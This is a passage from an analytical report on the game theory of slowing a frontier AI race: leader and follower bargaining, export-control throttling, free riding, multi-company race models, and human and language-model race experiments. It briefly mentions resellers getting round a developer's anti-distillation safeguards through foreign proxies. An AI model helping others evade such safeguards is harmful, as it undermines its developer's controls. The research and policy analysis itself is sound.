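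The other is that stopping is permanent, so a firm that stops alone can't restart if its rival doesn't follow. Stopping first would probably be less risky under an agreement that allowed restarting. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of resuming could help get firms to stop earlier, but it could also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

Stopping may not remove the danger if existing models remain unsafe. In that case, a firm's decision depends on how much risk further progress would add. A high but constant risk would not make the firm stop, because stopping would not reduce it. A higher background risk can prolong the race, since a firm that already expects disaster has less to lose by continuing.

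## Leaders and laggards: who gains from freezing the race

Two parties have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can monitor it, and those terms determine who is ahead while it lasts. A leader and a follower may therefore fail to agree even if both would rather slow down than race.

A freeze stops both parties where they are and so preserves the leader's advantage. Equal ceilings set the same limit for both, so the leader waits while the follower catches up. Proportional limits let both grow in a fixed ratio, as the naval treaty of 1922 did for battleships. They also make a ranking part of the agreement, which the lower-ranked party may resent even if the ratio is accurate.

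### Three agreements that all beat racing

A small change to Gan's game shows the problem. Keep his values for survival, control, catastrophe and cost, but suppose the two sides no longer split control equally. The leader gets 60 percent of it in a race, 70 percent under a freeze, 60 percent under proportional limits and 50 percent under equal ceilings. (A freeze is better for the leader than a race in this respect because the follower loses its chance to overtake.)

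A side with a share s of control then gets 0.9(1 + 4s) − 0.2 under an agreement and 0.6(1 + 4s) − 0.8 in a race. The last two columns give the previous section's detection threshold, (T − C)/(T − R), with T = 3.2 for both sides.

| Terms | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Detection that deters the leader | Detection that deters the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 3.22 | 1.78 | None needed | 58% |
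| Proportional limits | 2.86 | 2.14 | 17% | 43% |
| Equal ceilings | 2.50 | 2.50 | 36% | 29% |
| Race | 1.24 | 0.76 | | |

Every agreement at least doubles both sides' payoffs. But the leader likes the freeze best and equal ceilings least, and the follower has the opposite ranking. Better evidence about the danger of racing wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already want to stop.

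The terms also affect how hard the agreement is to enforce. Monitoring has to deter whichever side is more tempted to cheat, so a freeze needs a 58 percent chance of detection, while equal ceilings need only 36 percent. The easiest division to enforce gives the leader about 52 percent of control and needs a 32 percent chance of detection. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds more generally that lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. A state that suffers more from having no agreement will accept worse terms.

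### Patience makes both sides hold out

In repeated-game models, patience helps sustain restraint. Fearon's main result is that patience also makes each side hold out longer for the terms it wants.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states disagree about which of two deals to adopt, and each waits for the other to concede while the lack of an agreement hurts both. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose, and neither can respond to a violation until a fixed detection lag has passed.

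Suppose the leader holds out for a freeze, the follower holds out for equal ceilings, and the payoffs in the table are annual. If the follower concedes, the leader gains 0.72 a year indefinitely, which is worth 0.72/r at a discount rate of r. The leader loses 1.26 for each year of waiting, the difference between equal ceilings and racing. In the equilibrium with delay, each side is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. The leader is indifferent if the follower concedes at a yearly rate of 1.26r/0.72, or 1.75r. By the same reasoning, the leader concedes at a rate of 1.42r, so the expected delay is 1/(3.17r) years.

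| Discount rate per year | Longest detection lag a freeze can survive | Expected delay before any agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 10% | 5.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 5% | 10.8 years | 6.3 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the detection lag the agreement can survive. It also doubles the time the two sides spend racing before they have an agreement.

These are the longest average delays the model allows, and in other equilibria one side concedes sooner. The model also permits only two deals, whereas real negotiators could settle on a compromise such as proportional limits. Fearon acknowledges that when both sides know each other's payoffs and can offer any compromise, theory usually predicts immediate agreement. Standoffs can still last if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can hold out to show that it doesn't need one badly.

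In negotiations over a slowdown, the state that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer and is more likely to get its way. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely would have this advantage over one that is frightened. This is a problem for anyone campaigning for a slowdown, because a government that stresses the danger in public also shows its rival that it is in a hurry to reach a deal.

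A credible deadline helps negotiators reach agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. The approach of a dangerous AI capability could create similar pressure, but only if both sides expected it at roughly the same time.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the costs of an arms race while waiting for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of the negotiations, concludes instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they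 could imagine, which would make the situation a deadlock. Dulles's memo fits Fearon's reading better, but the two situations are hard to tell apart from the outside because both produce years without a deal.

Satellites had made monitoring feasible by the time of the SALT I talks on missile limits, which ended in 1972. The hardest arguments were about which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Fearon warns against concluding that cheating is a minor problem, because states seldom bargain seriously over terms they think nobody can enforce. Historians therefore mostly study negotiations in which monitoring already looked possible.

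### When the gap itself matters

So far, we have assumed that each side cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that states also care about who gains more. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he says a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners gain relatively more, even when its own gain is large.

Suppose each side values a deal at its own gain over racing minus a fraction k of its rival's gain. A freeze gives the leader a gain of 1.98 and the follower 1.02, so the follower refuses it once k is above 0.52. Equal ceilings give the leader 1.26 and the follower 1.74, so the leader refuses them once k is above 0.72. Proportional limits remain acceptable to both sides until k reaches 0.85. A moderate concern with relative gains therefore rules out the most lopsided terms and might make the choice easier.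 Every deal in the table fails only when each side minds its rival's gain almost as much as it values its own.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two or when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. A race that only the United States and China can win is close to the hardest case for cooperation. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the relative-gains argument instead of answering it.

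Fearon's account is more useful here because it explains why a gap would matter. A state has reason to fear its rival's larger gain when the rival could later use it for coercion and can't commit not to, and when the two states can't divide the gains so that their relative power stays the same. Fearon thinks the trade disputes usually cited as evidence show little fear of this kind and look more like ordinary bargaining over money. The fear is easier to justify with frontier AI, since a lead might become decisive. The balance may also be harder to preserve, because a fixed ratio of chips does not guarantee a fixed ratio of capability.

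### Permanent second place and the threat to throttle

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, claim that China will not accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious forms of throttling are restrictions on advanced chips, on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and on access to American models.

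The follower in the example would accept second place if the only alternative were a race, since 1.78 is better than 0.76. If China refuses, it may be holding out for better terms or may expect to win. A threat could shorten a holdout, but to persuade a government that expects to win, the threat would have to change the likely result of the race.

The evidence on what China's leaders would accept is thin and mostly second-hand. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the American columnist Mark Beall recounts mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, quotes a summer 2026 commentary in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which said American containment had failed to make China fall behind.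 It also relays reports that Beijing wanted looser export controls and relief on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Neither article suggests that China's government is resigned to second place.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a limit on frontier training that left deployment unrestricted would hurt China less than Goldstein and Salib's claim implies, though China might still object to a formal ranking.

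American proposals give China some grounds for suspicion. Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A country that is behind could reasonably see such a proposal as a freeze during which the gap is supposed to grow.

Throttling can also weaken the agreement it brings about. Suppose it cuts the follower's share of control in a race from 40 to 30 percent. The follower's payoff from racing falls from 0.76 to 0.52, which makes a freeze more attractive. But the follower would no longer restart if the leader cheated, because staying paused while the leader advances alone pays 0.6, more than racing does. Under equal ceilings, the leader could then cheat and get 3.2 instead of 2.5 without setting off a new race.

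China can also retaliate. Kyle Chan, who gave the testimony above, told NDTV that Beijing has stronger tools than before, including controls on rare earths, and that American data centers depend on many Chinese components. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war was effective enough to make President Trump back down. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that export controls have become a "two-way leverage contest".

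Using the threat may also weaken it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American controls of 2022 greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. A threat also works as a bargaining tool only if Washington would hold back in return for compliance. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as still undecided between making deals with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

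### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

The leader would have less need to bargain if its own slowdown also slowed the follower. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined this possibility in December 2026. It compared Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, and called this "drafting". One form is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers also copy proven techniques and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

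The analysis estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds a similar average lag of seven months between public releases. The estimate of 13 to 14 months rests largely on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

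If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. It might even grow, since American companies could keep using the models internally. Limits on training would reduce the American lead, though by less than one might expect. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so on these figures American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months. The author concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China in order to regulate.

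The estimate has several weak points. There is little direct evidence on distillation, and the institute calibrated its figure on scarce data, such as experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The author also thinks the true lead is about two months longer than release dates imply, because American companies keep their best models internal for longer. Adding those two months to Epoch's seven gives nine, which is more than the headline figure.

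Drafting may already be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. If so, China now gains less from drafting, and an American slowdown would slow it less. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will be enough, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model's code and actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. By its account, Chinese developers have drafted most in coding by AI agents, the skill that could most help AI systems build their successors.

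The argument is weakest for a long pause. The 13 to 14 months is how far a follower without help would trail a leader that keeps moving, not how quickly the follower would advance once the leader had stopped. As in Gan's model, the follower runs out of things to learn from the leader as the gap closes, and after that its speed depends on its own research. Drafting therefore makes a short slowdown safer for the leader but offers much less protection against being overtaken in a long one.

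### Paying the follower to stay behind

The leader could compensate the follower instead of threatening it. In the example, a freeze plus a payment of 0.36 a year gives both sides what proportional limits would give them. The leader keeps 2.86 and the follower gets 2.14.

But the more the follower doubts that the payments will continue, the less a freeze is worth to the leader. If the follower expects to receive only half of what the leader promises, the leader must promise 0.72. A leader that intends to keep this promise would be left with 2.50, no better than under equal ceilings.

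Access to its models is the easiest benefit for a leader to offer or withdraw. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday, after a private letter from the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access. A follower that relied on such access would have no time to prepare for losing it. Offering access is also risky for the leader because it makes the models easier to distill.

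Chips are harder to take back, which makes them better compensation, but they would also help the follower if it decided to cheat. In January 2026, the US government began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions as testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap at half of domestic sales. Members of Congress responded with a bill that would let lawmakers block such licenses. Beijing reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional cases, partly to support its own chip industry. GZERO Media reports that in November, Washington tightened the rules on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. A Chinese negotiator who was offered chips for the next ten years would have to consider what Congress and later presidents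 might do.

A promise by the leader to share the future wealth from AI, or not to use its advantage for coercion, would address the follower's fears more directly. These promises are the hardest to believe because the leader would have to keep them when it is strongest. Fearon identified this commitment problem in shifts of power.

The leader could make its offer more credible by paying early, or by exchanging goods that both sides can stop supplying. The 2025 truce between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, took the second approach, exchanging rare earths for lower tariffs. Chu (2026) reports in *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* that Beijing used the truce to prepare new forms of pressure, so the contest continued. A similar exchange could support a slowdown as long as the United States needs Chinese minerals and components, but a country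 with a decisive lead in AI might not need them for long.

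## The number of actors, outsiders and free riding

An agreement between two developers may be worth little if a third keeps racing. Larger groups also find it harder to punish a member that defects. If one of ten countries refuses to slow down, the other nine can retaliate only by giving up what they gain from each other's restraint.

### Why only three of ten countries join

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) works out how many countries will join a treaty when none can be forced to. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Holding back takes 2.5 from a country's own payoff and adds 1 to every country's payoff, including its own. A country that holds back alone ends up 1.5 worse off, so none does. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

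Ten countries first choose whether to join the agreement, and the members then decide together whether to hold back. If k members hold back, each gets k − 2.5, compared with zero if nobody does, so they hold back only if there are at least three of them. With three members, each member gets 0.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 3. A fourth country would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the three left, the other two would stop holding back, and the country that left would drop from 0.5 to zero. Membership therefore settles at three, and the ten countries together get 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten held back.

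Outsiders do better than members, so a country benefits from refusing early. If the countries choose one after another, the first seven refuse and the last three join.

The ten could threaten to abandon all restraint unless everyone joins. But if one country refused, carrying out the threat would make the other nine give up 6.5 each, and they could agree not to do it. The same problem limits the treaty when the game is repeated. Under Barrett's punishment, a country that cheats must hold back alone for one period while the others advance and get 1 each. In a treaty of three, the other two prefer this to forgiving the cheater at once, which would give them 0.5 each. In a treaty of ten, forgiving gives the others 7.5 each, so the cheater can count on being forgiven.

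Full participation is possible when there is little to gain from it. If each country gave up 9.5 by restraining itself, nine countries couldn't benefit without the tenth, so all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5.

Barrett assumes that members always keep their promises, so better monitoring wouldn't attract more members. He also limits his theory to relations between states, because a government or a court can hold companies to an agreement.

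### When one outsider is enough

In this example each country's restraint helps by the same amount whatever the others do, which describes pollution cuts reasonably well. AI may be different, because a single racing developer might cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, in which the amount of a public good equals the smallest individual contribution (Hirshleifer 1983, *From weakest-link to best-shot*). The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face this problem because the risk depends only on the firm furthest ahead.

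Suppose each of the ten countries gets 10 if all of them hold back and nothing otherwise, and holding back still reduces a country's payoff by 2.5. A country that leaves a treaty that all ten have joined then lowers its own payoff from 7.5 to zero, so no country wants to free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be lowest under this rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it.

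A country that holds back while any other races loses 2.5 and gains nothing in return. It will comply only if it thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that all the others will comply. If the others decide independently, it must think each is at least 25 percent likely to comply when there is one rival, 50 percent when there are two, 71 percent when there are four, and 86 percent when there are nine. If one outsider is certain to race, no country has a reason to comply, even if the other nine trust each other completely.

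A large number of actors doesn't by itself make a slowdown agreement unstable. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result on stopping under perfect transparency extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the next will see it and stop too, down to the last one. The result fails if one firm would never stop, or if the others can't see what that firm is doing.

The pure weakest-link case probably overstates the power of an outsider. If each of ten racers independently had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 65 percent, and restraint by nine of them would cut it to 10 percent. That reduction would be well worth having, but it would also bring back the temptation to free ride. The damage an outsider does to an agreement also depends on how close the outsider is to a dangerous capability, and one far behind the frontier may pose little danger for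 years.

### Three racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a case between these extremes, in which every company adds to a shared risk. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Otherwise, one wins a prize for commercial leadership, and a company that completes the takeoff a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it.

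Let V be the cumulative hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe, when it is small) that disappears if all three companies take a month longer. A company that delays alone removes only V/3. The delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, all three delay together and their odds don't change, so the delay is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25 percent.

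This difference has a large effect on speed. Racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the three companies stretches it to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. Gan took the figures for the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at that speed. The model itself is used to estimate how much they would slow down together. Their research would fall to 0.06 percent of computing power, close to a halt. A rule that could delay the takeoff by at most a year would reduce the risk only to 47 percent.

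Companies race because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Without the contest for the prize, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies still competed but counted all of the danger their own research adds, the risk would be 33 percent, and removing the contest would then close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because ignoring two-thirds of the danger makes every benefit of speed, including the prize, count three times as much relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the risk from racing is 25 percent instead of 75.

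Policies that make arriving first less valuable could therefore help even without an agreement. If a head start affected the odds half as much, racing companies would take about 29 months, with a 49 percent risk.

Audits of safety work would reduce the risk much less without a common rule on speed. If all companies had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

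Even the common rule may allow a pace that is too fast for everyone else, because it counts only the companies' own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on people outside the companies.

### One company's restraint, and open research

If one of the three companies adopted the common rule's pace alone, its rivals would slow down only partly, cutting the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds all three.

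If one company slows down slightly, its rivals might speed up. Each company in the model has some value that it keeps whether or not it wins the prize. With N companies, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value, and they speed up if it is less. The threshold is 3 for three companies, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, and 8 for four, so the prize would have to be much larger for restraint to spread among four companies.

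Gan also finds that fully open research would slow companies to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. If every company published its findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also change everyone's danger and arrival date in the same proportion, so each company would weigh danger against arrival date as the whole industry does.

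Real openness would fall short of this. A company that publishes late keeps a head start until then, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. This omission is probably the most serious for a slowdown agreement, because the result holds for a fixed group of companies and publication could bring in new ones.

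### Whether more companies mean more danger

In Gan's model, adding companies makes the race faster.

| Companies | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five companies.

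In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, as teams do in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a company can't escape a catastrophe by leaving the race, so it may as well try to win.

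This model is more optimistic about one company's restraint. A company that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, rivals may respond either way, so it would be risky for a company to slow down alone and assume the others will follow.

Earlier work by one of the three economists reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, everyone ends up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make companies deploy AI too early, but also that they may hold back to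 learn from a rival's experience. So the models don't support a general rule that fewer companies are safer. They are more consistent in showing that even two can be enough for a dangerous race, which means mergers alone wouldn't remove the need for an agreement.

### Bringing outsiders in

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. This protects the first countries to sign from holding back alone, but it is less effective against free riders. If nine of Barrett's ten countries had ratified a treaty that required all ten, each would gain 6.5 by waiving the clause, so the tenth could wait for them to do so. In the weakest-link version, nine countries gain nothing by going ahead without the tenth, so the clause is believable. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that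 the clauses mainly help countries coordinate.

Trade measures make staying out less attractive. In the ten-country example, an outsider gains 1.5 by not joining, so a penalty above 1.5 would bring it in. Suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.2 without reducing the member's own. Three members could impose a penalty of only 0.6, but eight could impose 1.6, and the last two countries would then join. A clause that delayed the treaty's entry into force until eight countries had ratified it could help it reach that number.

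The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known success of this kind. Nearly every country joined, and Barrett credits its threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders. But he explains that the benefits of a ban so outweighed its cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it, but it did not have to persuade the largest producers to give up something they wanted to keep.

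Frontier AI would be a comparable case only if the leading states were already convinced that racing was against their interests. Trade measures also work best against an outsider that needs its trading partners more than they need it. China has shown it can retaliate effectively, so these measures are more likely to bring smaller countries into an agreement that the United States and China have already made than to bring in either of those two.

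Members could also deny outsiders the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. This doesn't require the outsider's consent, so it can work even against a government that no penalty would persuade. It is less effective if the outsider already has a large stock of chips or can make its own. Restrictions can also speed up a country's efforts to become self-sufficient, as Rhodium Group argued about the American controls of 2022.

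Limits on computing power can also backfire. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few companies it also lowers the risk of doom, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. Taking resources away could therefore make a small group of racing companies more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The argument against taking resources away applies less to an outsider left with too little computing power to reach the frontier.

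### How many actors can reach the frontier

The number of actors depends on how far behind a developer can be and still matter. The AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses has three frontier companies. The White House Accord had six corporate signatories in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. An agreement among three of the five AI developers on that list would leave out two American competitors, as well as the Chinese developers, whom ChinaTalk put six to seven months behind in December. A one-year pause would give all of these outsiders time to catch up.

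An agreement between governments would have far fewer parties than one between companies. The United States and China could each bind their own companies by law, which would turn a game among many companies into one between two states. Other countries would then matter to the extent that they could host a frontier project of their own or a company trying to escape the rules.

Open-weight releases make this more likely. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer can't take it back. Gan distinguishes the hazard of having a model of a given capability in use from the hazard of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. An open release spreads the first hazard immediately. It spreads the second only to those with enough computing power to continue training, but they no longer have to start from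 scratch. An agreement that limited training but allowed its members to publish their best models would therefore add to the number of capable outsiders.

Falling costs have a similar but slower effect. Even if staying at the frontier becomes more expensive, better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of matching an older model. Suppose matching today's best model costs $1 billion, and this cost falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would be about $37 million, which many more companies and governments could afford. If a pause held its members at today's level, the number of potential racers would therefore grow every year. In the weakest-link example, going from three parties to ten raises the confidence each party needs in every other from 50 to 86 percent. Limits on chip production and algorithmic research could slow this growth, but algorithmic research would be harder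 to monitor than large training runs because it needs far less equipment.

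## Laboratory experiments and wargames

The models assume that each party works out and makes its best choice. Experiments can test this assumption by paying volunteers according to how well they do in a simplified race or dilemma. Some of the volunteers' choices differ sharply from the models' predictions.

### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an online version of the two-player race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each player took the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. They then saw each other's choice and progress. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth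 £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of losing all their earnings from the race, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

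Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60, and that their taste for gambling would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its higher rate of unsafe play is weak evidence that risk matters. About 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and allow for the pairing of players.

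The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. This table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **One Unsafe choice, rival always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **Always Unsafe, rival always Safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Both always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

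A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize if the rival stays safe, and takes on only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, a player facing a trusting rival did best by cheating once, preferably too late for the rival to respond. When a tiny lead wins everything, the danger of reckless development does little to deter a small violation.

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.9, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. But in the type of analysis they had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical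 significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe throughout.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

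The risk in this experiment was also private. A reckless winner could lose everything, but the loser kept what they had earned. In the one-shot models, restraint is worthwhile mainly because players fear a shared catastrophe, which this experiment leaves out. The players also could not communicate or make an agreement. The results therefore show how people behave under competitive pressure alone. Fernández Domingos and Han list coordinated slowdown among the extensions that still need testing.

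### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same two-player race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent.

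GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but averages hide most of the difference between models and people. Pham and colleagues grouped the players by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. According to the table above, two players who always make the same choice would maximize their joint earnings this way. Copies of one model can coordinate like this without communicating, but two rival companies couldn't rely on doing so.

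The models also followed the prompt's cues about risk. Describing a model's fictional executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised the rate of unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, unsafe play had almost no relation to their measured taste for gambling.

Pham and colleagues ran races of three, four and five players with two of the models. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's was 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily with group size, and larger races also had different payoffs and longer prompts. With only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, the results can't settle the theorists' disagreement about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

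It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. A government that used a language model to predict its rival's behavior might get opposite answers depending on which supplier's model it used or how it described the rival.

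### Cooperation that is possible but doesn't happen

A much larger body of experiments tests whether the threat of losing a rival's cooperation deters cheating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. The participants played prisoner's dilemmas, and in most treatments each game had a fixed chance of continuing after every round. This chance serves as the discount factor δ. When a game ended, players started another, so they could learn from experience.

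The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a game.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation can be an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |

The threat works, since far more people cooperate when δ is high enough to make cooperation stable. But about half still defect, even after 14 games. The gap between the rows grows with practice mainly because people learn to stop cooperating when δ is too low to sustain it. Rivals racing to build superintelligence may get only one game, so the first column, where the gap is just 17 points, is probably the better guide.

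Cooperation is more common when it also passes a stricter test called risk dominance. A player is unsure whether the rival will always race or will follow a grim trigger, cooperating until someone cheats. Cooperation is risk dominant if it is the better choice even when both are equally likely. In terms of the four payoffs, this requires

δ ≥ (T − C + R − S) / (T − S).

With the numbers used throughout, cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.32, but it is risk dominant only if δ is at least 0.42. By the fifteenth game, 63 percent of people cooperated when cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 20 percent when it wasn't.

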